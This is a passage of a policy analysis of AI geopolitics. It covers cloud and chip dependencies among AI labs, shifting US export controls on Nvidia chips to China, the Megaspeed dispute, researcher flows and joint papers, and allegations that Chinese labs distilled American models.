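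The census covers clouds that anyone can rent, and cloud companies don't publish how many chips each region holds. It is therefore better evidence about countries' choices than about the position of leading labs, which use huge dedicated sites such as Amazon's Rainier campus for Anthropic. But it does show a problem with race models that measure a player's capability by its compute. Google owns TPUs that Anthropic rents. Counting them as Google's overstates what Google can use to train Gemini, while counting them as Anthropic's ignores Google's power over what happens when the lease ends.

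### Do shared machines give rivals shared interests?

Google's dealings with Anthropic are the best case for saying that they do. Suppose a customer is about to spend $100 on AI, and Google would make a $50 profit if they chose Gemini. If they instead buy Claude through Google's cloud, Google keeps about $16, based on the average fee for 2025 calculated in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Suppose Google also makes $10 from renting chips to Anthropic, and Anthropic makes a $30 profit, of which Google's 13.4 per cent stake is worth about $4. Google gains about $30 in total, so it would still rather sell Gemini, but losing the sale to Claude costs it $20 instead of $50.

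If the customer chose a model that ran entirely on another company's machines, Google would get nothing. Its ties to Anthropic therefore soften their rivalry and give Google a reason to help Anthropic against others. They also explain why Google, if it wants profit, may rent chips to a competitor that a company intent only on beating Anthropic would refuse to supply. Changing Google's payoff in this way repairs the single-actor account here and yields a testable prediction that Google should become less willing to rent out chips when it can earn more by using them for Gemini than Anthropic will pay.

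Owning shares in a rival would by itself give a lab only a weak reason for restraint. In the earlier example of labs with shared owners, a lab preferred to pause only if it owned more than a quarter of a racing rival, and Google's stake in Anthropic is about half that size.

Companies can also have an interest in each other's sales without having an interest in safety. Nvidia sells chips that both OpenAI and Anthropic use and has invested in both, so it does best when both expand. The shared-ownership argument works when racing destroys value for the common owner, but a faster race usually brings a chip seller more orders. Nvidia's stakes therefore give it no reason to ask either lab to slow down unless it fears a disaster that would damage its own business.

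A pause would cost the cloud companies Google and Amazon less than it would cost a supplier paid by the hour, because Anthropic must pay them their minimums even if it slows down. They could afford to support a pause as long as Anthropic stayed solvent and they did not expect to lose customers to a competitor that kept going.

### When the owner of a bottleneck can act alone

A supplier's power over a lab depends on how much the supplier would lose by cutting the lab off, whether the contract allows a cutoff, and how quickly the lab can find a replacement. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic shows all three. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the deal's two main agreements will be worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, almost as much as Anthropic's entire monthly computing bill in the third quarter. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and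 the first exit is possible by early April 2027. Much of the capacity that might replace SpaceX's arrives later than that.

While compute is scarce, SpaceX's threat to leave the contract may be credible even though it would lose a great deal of rent, because it could probably find another customer or use the chips to train Grok. In a glut, SpaceX would need Anthropic's rent, and Anthropic could threaten to leave for a cheaper provider.

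Google, Amazon and Microsoft have less freedom to cancel, but a supplier can harm a lab without cancelling anything. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of other labs they have invested in. Sean reports that Microsoft has already said some of the chip capacity it rents from others is running late. If Microsoft fails to deliver part of Anthropic's order, Anthropic can cancel that part, but the money saved wouldn't replace the missing chips.

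Suppliers also depend on the labs. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI supplied $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of the total and more than Xbox. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier business. Anthropic's contract makes up about 19 per cent of the future revenue that Amazon's cloud customers have committed to. Cutting off either lab would hurt its supplier at once, which gives both sides a reason for the kind of restraint that Keohane and Nye expected between closely tied countries.

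ASML and TSMC would be the hardest firms to replace, but they have the least reason to take sides, because they sell to nearly everyone and don't compete to build the leading AI models. The cloud companies do compete, but a lab can use several of them. Google comes closest to having both the motive and the means to take sides, because it designs chips, runs data centres and sells Gemini.

A government may have reasons to use a bottleneck even when the bottleneck's owner does not. The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's chips to China, although Nvidia wanted to keep selling them there. A bottleneck therefore gives the power to act alone mainly to owners that can bear the lost sales and to states that can order owners to accept them. Information is easier to use. When Amazon called officials in June about Claude's safeguards, for example, it broke no supply contract.

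### Paying for more landlords

Both labs have responded by spreading their business across cloud providers. In an October 2025 settlement, Microsoft gave up much of its control over OpenAI. OpenAI gained the freedom to use other clouds partly by promising to spend another $250 billion with Microsoft, and four months later it expanded its deal with Amazon.

Anthropic has added smaller cloud suppliers alongside the big three. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic may spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, which do not sell leading models of their own. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it is also leasing equipment for data centres that other firms will build and manage. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

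Even this programme relies on familiar partners. Forlini lists the programme's largest sources of potential finance as Broadcom ($42 billion), Google ($20 billion) and Amazon ($15 billion). Broadcom's share is in loans that Anthropic can use to cover lease payments. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent and Broadcom could convert the debt into shares at a 15 per cent discount, which would leave Anthropic less independent.

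Anthropic says that raising money from the public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and lenders. If independence is its goal, it should use that money to replace financing from rivals, even where the rivals' financing is cheaper. So far, it has also planned to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031.

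## Nvidia's chip sales to China and the governments behind them

A government can order the owner of a bottleneck to give up sales, and the United States has done this to Nvidia since October 2022. It has also repeatedly changed which sales Nvidia must give up. In 2025 it banned the main chip Nvidia sold in China, allowed it again three months later, and then approved a much stronger one. In 2026 China's government kept most of the stronger chips out.

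A single state that wanted to stay ahead of China could defend either of two policies. It could refuse to sell chips to China, so that Chinese developers had less compute, or it could sell good chips but not the best ones, so that Chinese developers came to depend on American hardware and Chinese chip makers lost customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues for selling chips to keep China dependent, and says that bans push Chinese rivals to improve. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues against selling them. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he thinks that China will build its own chip industry regardless, and that American chips would only help its AI developers in the meantime.

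Each man's argument suits his company. Huang has told investors that China is a $50 billion market, while Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and is itself short of compute. Huang presents exports as the way to win the rivalry with China, though one might expect a firm that wants to export to play that rivalry down. Neither company gives anything up by taking its position, so neither position shows that the company puts the national contest first.

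The choice between the two policies depends on facts about China, such as how fast its own chips are improving and whether Chinese buyers would stay with Nvidia. If a state acts as a single strategist, its policy should change when the evidence about those facts changes, whereas if policy comes from a contest among officials and companies, it should change when one of them gains or loses influence.

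### The H20, banned and released

The Biden administration's first controls, in October 2022, barred Nvidia's best AI chips from China, mainly because China's armed forces could use them. Nvidia designed slower versions that fell just below the limits. Officials tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit them. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and allies protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

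In April 2025 the administration blocked the H20 as well. Lawmakers of both parties had asked for this after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January. Huang said the April restrictions could cost Nvidia $15 billion in revenue, according to Liberal.gr's *Γερουσιαστές των ΗΠΑ προειδοποιούν τον CEO της Nvidia για το επικείμενο ταξίδι*. He met President Donald Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences after all. On CNBC, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons for the reversal: selling China older chips would get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and the licences were part of a trade deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets.

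In August the White House agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell chips in China in exchange for 15 per cent of the sales, a deal that divided Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The payment fits neither policy, because taking a share of the revenue does not make a dangerous chip safer, and a seller who wants to make customers dependent on its product does not usually add a charge.

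### The H200 and its conditions

On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that restrictions had not slowed China's progress and that China would no longer accept weakened chips. Within a week Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, by the measure the export rules use.

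At the time, Congress was considering the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority over buyers in China for AI chips. Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got the measure removed from the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. But in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block individual export licences, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The committee had a Republican chair, and the bill would restrain a Republican president.

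The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Trump's decision into effect that month by reviewing such exports case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what a company shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, testing them in the United States also let the government collect its 25 per cent share as an import tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

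BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell, according to licensing records released on 19 November with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for about 31 per cent of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Some may have been added to the list only after BIS approved the sales, which would weaken the evidence that BIS and the Pentagon disagreed.

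Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) notes that the records, which end in May, mark these approved orders as "not shipped". Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

### Buyers that Beijing held back

China's regulators had turned against Nvidia's chips before the H200 was on offer. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's "addicted" remark had offended Chinese officials and hardened their stance. If that is right, arguing publicly for making China dependent on the chips made that outcome less likely. In November Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

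Beijing treated the H200 similarly. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government was restricting sales that Washington had licensed. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

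Nvidia still reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That money can hardly have paid for the chips in Hong Kong, because spread over 600,000 of them it comes to $4,000 each, a fraction of an H200's price. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

Chinese AI companies wanted more chips than their government let in, because their customers' demand for AI was growing. Chinese chip makers such as Huawei gained from the restrictions, which left them customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese government also pressed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Graylin opposes broad export controls and stresses that the labs compete fiercely with one another, but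 accepts that the state can direct them when it sees critical interests at stake.

Local governments both promoted Chinese chips and approved projects that planned to use Nvidia's. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that provinces with many data centres were cutting electricity bills by up to half for centres that used Chinese chips, which need more power for the same work. Yet Bloomberg had found in July 2025 that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved data centres whose plans called for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, most of them types that the United States had banned. Bloomberg could not establish how the developers expected to get the chips, and officials who wanted investment in a poor region had a reason not to ask them.

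### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies have also obtained American compute from smuggled chips and from rented chips that stay abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. An American rule of October 2023 had forbidden exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover renting out a chip's computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. Renting therefore appeared legal, although it defeated the controls' purpose of denying China compute.

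Blocking imports of American chips while letting Chinese labs rent them abroad is also hard to reconcile with China's stated aim of relying on its own technology. A united Chinese government might have wanted this policy anyway, since it would reserve the home market for Huawei while Chinese labs trained on better chips elsewhere. This would explain why Beijing refuses American chips and also objects when Washington restricts them. But the same pattern would appear if regulators had stopped the imports they could see at the border and left the labs to find compute abroad.

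Evidence of smuggling is easy to overstate. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" in leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers trained them on Blackwells. Nvidia is not allowed to sell these chips, the generation after the H200, to China. But even if the study is right, it shows only which kind of chip the developers used, and they could have rented Blackwells in Malaysia without smuggling any.

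The most prominent suspected smuggler is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. BIS began investigating it in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department, which is still examining whether Megaspeed broke the law, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The company says there is no evidence that it sent chips to China, and no court has ruled on the case.

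Renting may be worth far more to Nvidia than its licensed sales, which at $2.4 billion a quarter come to less than $10 billion a year. After the United States restricted rentals in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected no loss because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If Kress is right, Nvidia's lobbying over China was more about future market share than present income.

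### "Commerce has the pen"

The disagreement inside the American government became public after a scandal at Nvidia. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. China denies the spying allegation, and Jensen Huang says he did not believe it. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to bring him back.

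On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that his department, the Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. "Commerce has the pen," he added. *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) gives his remarks in full. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Commerce Secretary Lutnick resisted for about a year because he feared worsening the trade war with China. They also say that he had received a memo on Megaspeed from Secretary of State Marco Rubio, and that Bessent confronted him about it in the White House Situation Room. Commerce denies the confrontation. According to its public record, the department had added no company to the Entity List in more than a year.

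Two days after Bessent spoke, BIS (2026) announced a rule on renting and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This unusual wording lets Commerce publish the rule while disowning it, and WilmerHale read it as a sign of a split between agencies. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List.

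In early December 2026 the main American rules are these:

| Conduct | Rule |
|---|---|
| Selling H200s to China | BIS decides case by case; 25 per cent tariff and limits on quantity |
| Selling Blackwells or newer chips to China | Barred |
| Supplying chips to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies "significant" compute | Licence required above a threshold equal to roughly 760 H200s |
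| Selling advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence required, with an exception for qualifying American companies |

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Despite its earlier advice, BIS maintains that its 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along.

Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports that its leaders have agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The measures would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict more chipmaking machines, and require a way to track chips sent abroad. None was law when Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

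### How much Nvidia shaped policy

Some of Nvidia's influence on policy is documented. Lutnick said on a podcast in January 2026 that he had promised Huang "really easy access to the president" (quoted in Radar Online's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's Boast That He Gave Jensen Huang Really Easy*, 2026). At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor of the Gain AI Act, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Huang said he did not recall calling the bill "detrimental" to the United States, although he had said so to reporters. He testified that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. But Nvidia had also helped decide which rules it would have to comply with.

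Other claims remain allegations. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asks whether Nvidia's donations had bought favourable treatment, including $25 million that she said it had pledged for Trump's White House ballroom. The timing of gifts and decisions is not enough to show whether they had. Warren also said that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. If she was referring to the newly published licences, those were approvals rather than sales, and some were for AMD's chips. The New York Times reported that BIS dropped its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's lawyers made contact. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and an unnamed person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened.

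Huang's testimony complicates the view that the government was doing Nvidia's bidding. He said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the company's own "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Commerce acted 17 months later. Yet in November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China, and he testified that he could not recall when he learned of Teter's decision. Lawmakers who questioned both men in private said that Teter had contradicted Huang, KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports. If Huang's account is true, Nvidia's lawyers and its chief executive were acting on different information, and officials who asked for Nvidia's position on Megaspeed could have received different answers from each.

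### One strategy or a changing balance

The table sets the American decisions beside what had changed shortly before each one.

| Decision | Main advocates | New evidence about China | Other recent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the H20, April 2025 | Lawmakers of both parties | DeepSeek's success | A new tariff war |
| Release the H20, July 2025 | Nvidia, Lutnick | None obvious | Trade truce; Huang's meeting with Trump |
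| Allow the H200, December 2025 | Nvidia | Beijing's rejection of the H20 | Trump's summit with Xi Jinping; Huang's meeting with Trump |
| Restrict rentals, November 2026 | Treasury, National Security Council | Signs that Chinese labs had trained on Blackwells | Nvidia scandal; Republican defeat in the midterm elections |
| List Megaspeed, November 2026 | Treasury, State, Defense, Trade Representative | None obvious | The same, and Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen |

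A single strategy of denial or dependence explains these decisions poorly, but the first three fit fairly well with a state that also wanted peace with China on trade. Such a state would block chips during a tariff war, release them in return for magnets, and offer better ones after a friendly summit. It would also avoid blacklisting Chinese companies and their suppliers, and Commerce avoided doing so for more than a year. Even the ban on Blackwells was not fixed. Trump has repeatedly supported it, but in August 2025 he said he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version.

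If this repair is right, the United States would be expected to avoid new restrictions just before meeting China's leader. But BIS published the rental rule four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump may have wanted something to bargain with, but then he would probably have offered to soften the rule, and it still took effect on the day of the meeting.

The Megaspeed listing is even harder to explain if the government is treated as a single actor. Lutnick reportedly received Rubio's memo in May, and four agencies had pressed for action for months, so the government already had most of the relevant information. By November, Huang was in disgrace and Lutnick was fighting for his job. Allison's bargaining model, in which policy depends on who has power inside the government, predicts this pattern. The outcome on 23 November also looks like a bargain, because the security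 agencies got the listing on the same day that Trump got Huang back.

The dispute predated the scandal, however. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* described a small group working on a rental rule before the scandal broke. The scandal may have affected only when that group won.

Realists expect governments to settle such differences when the stakes are high. In June 2026 Bessent and Lutnick did so within about a day, when they forced Anthropic to restrict its new models. But they disagreed over Megaspeed during the same months. The stakes were high in both disputes, but in June the government faced an urgent request and a company it could order to act at once. The Megaspeed decision had no deadline, so the department in charge of it could get its way by not acting.

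### Records that could settle it

A committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote. If Bessent described the agencies' views correctly, State, Defense and Treasury would have had three of the five votes. If the committee's minutes showed no vote on Megaspeed before November, that would suggest that Commerce, which chairs the committee, had kept the matter off the agenda. If they showed that State and Defense voted against listing the company, that would contradict Bessent and support the explanation that the government had a single cautious strategy.

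The agencies' advice on the H200 licences would help in the same way. If the Defense Department objected to the sales to Tencent and Commerce approved them anyway, the 879,000 approvals were one faction's policy. The coming vote on the defence bill will reveal less, because members cannot vote on its chip measures separately from soldiers' pay. Lutnick has reportedly agreed to testify on 10 December, and two Democrats have told him to preserve his records, according to Financial Express's *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

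The next licensing decisions will test whether factions shape policy, even without access to archives. The Treasury and the National Security Council now have more say. If BIS starts refusing H200 sales that it would have approved in the spring, and Chinese chips are no better or worse than they were then, a shift in the balance of factions is the more likely cause.

China has no comparable public record. Its regulators often give companies instructions informally and publish neither licences nor dissents, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people at the companies. This makes China look more united than the United States, even if its ministries disagree just as much.

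China's own proposed export controls show the difficulty. On 16 October 2026 the government published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft would restrict deploying listed models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

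A single state might have designed these exemptions to keep control of its best technology while its models spread around the world. Or security officials might have wanted stricter rules, and labs that depend on income from abroad might have won the exceptions. BIS named the agencies behind its rental rule, but China's commerce ministry published its draft without saying who had asked for what. The H200s that did get into China are just as hard to interpret, since the 10,000 or so that each large internet company received could be a ration that Beijing planned or a concession that the companies extracted.

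## Researchers, papers and models that cross between American and Chinese labs

Neither the United States nor China consistently behaves like a closed, self-interested actor, which would keep the researchers it trained, hide its best methods and refuse to build products on the other country's models. Customs officers can stop chips but not the knowledge of how to train models on them. Chinese universities educated many of the people who do AI research in America, American companies build on Chinese models, and in 2026 China undid an American company's purchase of a start-up in Singapore.

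### Where researchers trained and where they work

The best evidence on whether Chinese researchers leave America is *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). It tracked 100 researchers who had a first degree from China, worked or studied at American institutions, and had a paper at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

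Counting the researchers who left can understate their influence. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among China's best. The study also leaves out everyone who arrived after 2019, and six years may be too short to capture many returns. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, which draws on the conference profiles of 10,969 researchers, finds that those who return usually do so after seven to ten years.

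Fewer Chinese graduates may now be going abroad. In 2019, 29 per cent of the NeurIPS authors in the original sample of 675 had a first degree from China. By 2025 half did, according to Economist data in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, based on a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent.

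American institutions nevertheless came to rely more on graduates of Chinese universities, who made up 27 per cent of their leading researchers in 2019 and 38 per cent in 2022, a figure that KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites. China was producing so many graduates that it could keep more of them and still supply a larger share of America's researchers.

All these studies count conference authors and infer their origin from where they earned their first degree. Leading labs publish little about their best models, so the people who train those models may not be counted. A degree from Beijing also doesn't show someone's citizenship or whether they still talk to anyone there.

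Nobody publishes a similar count of moves between leading labs, so the evidence is mostly individual cases of well-known researchers. KrASIA mentions Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. zhangxinyue (2025) notes that five of the twelve founders of Elon Musk's xAI are of Chinese descent. But descent is a poor measure of ties to Chinese labs, since at least one of the five, Greg Yang, studied at Harvard.

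### What joint papers can show

At NeurIPS in 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers, about 3 per cent, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, according to WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*. Whether that is a lot depends on how much joint work one would expect from two countries that produce so many papers. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that the two countries collaborated less than expected between 2000 and 2021, and that the shortfall became more significant over time.

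The number of AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, according to Stanford figures cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors fell from 2020 to 2024, which the study links to less collaboration between the two countries and attributes to political rivalry.

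*The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022. Politics is only one possible cause. The share fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology, but one would expect a larger drop in engineering if governments had mainly discouraged work on sensitive technology. Growth in a country's own research can also lower the share. If its output doubles from 100 papers to 200 while its joint papers rise from 30 to 40, the joint share falls from 30 to 20 per cent even though nobody has stopped collaborating.

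Counting joint papers may also understate their importance. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that joint papers have more impact than papers from either country alone. This could mean that collaboration improves research, or that successful researchers find foreign partners more easily.

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

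Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 under the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee. Now called Microsoft Research Asia, it let graduates of Chinese universities do leading research without moving to America. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers* credits it with two of the most influential AI papers to come out of China, including the 2016 paper on ResNet. ResNet lets information skip layers of a neural network, so engineers can train much deeper networks. Large language models still use this technique.

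Kaiming He, the first of ResNet's four authors, went to Facebook. Sun Jian and Zhang Xiangyu joined Megvii, a Chinese company known for face recognition, and Ren Shaoqing co-founded Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company. Among other former staff, Wang Jian built Alibaba's cloud business and Zhang Yaqin became president of Baidu.

A race model that treats each country's capability as separate doesn't fit ResNet well. An American company paid for the work, researchers in Beijing did it, and anyone could read the paper. Chinese companies then hired three of ResNet's four inventors.

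Microsoft has since limited the connection but not ended it. In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that the company was seeking visas to move some of the laboratory's best researchers to Vancouver. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Microsoft's leaders had been debating the laboratory's future. They had barred it from work on quantum computing and face recognition, and excluded its researchers from the small group with early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft has also opened branches of the laboratory in Tokyo and Singapore.

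This compromise is consistent with Microsoft acting as a single profit-seeking company, since it wants both Chinese talent and the American government's business. But the restrictions divided the company by country, giving researchers in Beijing and Seattle different access to its most important technology.

### How methods spread

A company can lose a technical lead without losing any staff. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that merely releasing a product can help rivals. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it disclosed little about how the model worked. But rivals now knew that using more computation on each answer improved results, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later.

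The timing alone doesn't prove that o1 caused R1, since researchers had long discussed the idea. Some technology also spreads slowly. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and on skills that nobody can write down.

Open-weight releases have helped both countries by letting others study and adapt the models. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Graylin adds that Chinese labs usually publish detailed papers with their models, so American labs have less need to extract those labs' methods in other ways.

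### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce its answers. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, such as 0.6 for "rain", 0.3 for "snow" and 0.1 for "fog". If *p* is the teacher's probability for each word and *q* the student's, training can minimise −Σ *p* log *q*, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. A developer who has downloaded the teacher can see all three probabilities, but a customer of a closed model usually sees only the word the model outputs and must ask many more questions to learn as much.

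That helps explain the scale of the distillation campaigns that American labs allege. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a House committee.

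On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot had released Kimi K3 that month and attributed the model's gains to changes in its design. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available for a few weeks at most, so Moonshot had very little time to distil it. Fable 5's answers might have improved K3 late in training but can hardly account for K3's basic abilities.

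Anthropic's accusations, like its case against chip sales to China, suit its interests. There is better evidence from the Chinese side that distillation matters. A person familiar with Z.AI said that stronger safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

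Labs routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and Anthropic calls the method legitimate. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, proposes that the United States punish the use of fraudulent accounts rather than distillation itself, since any customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

### American products on Chinese models

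Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups build on Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen because the models perform well and cost little. The company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, presented its Composer 2 model as its own, but according to Graylin it had adapted Kimi K2.5. If Beijing-based Moonshot trained K2.5 partly on Claude's answers, as Anthropic's February accusation suggests, some of Claude's skill may have passed through K2.5 into an American product that competes with Anthropic's.

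On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report criticizing US companies for using Chinese open-weight models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker. They called the use of these models a security risk, warned that removing them later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want America to produce more open models.

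This dependence gives China less power than American chips give the United States. Neither of the two uses of a hub that Farrell and Newman describe works well here. Beijing can't switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, and a model running on Airbnb's own machines doesn't have to send anything back to its developer. China could stop the release of future models. A developer might also hide a flaw in a current model, and that risk is harder to rule out.

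American companies disagree about what to do. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft organised a letter defending open-weight models, and 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The letter also defended distillation, but distinguished legitimate uses from misappropriation. Anthropic did not sign, and replied three days later that it had never sought a ban on open weights but wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

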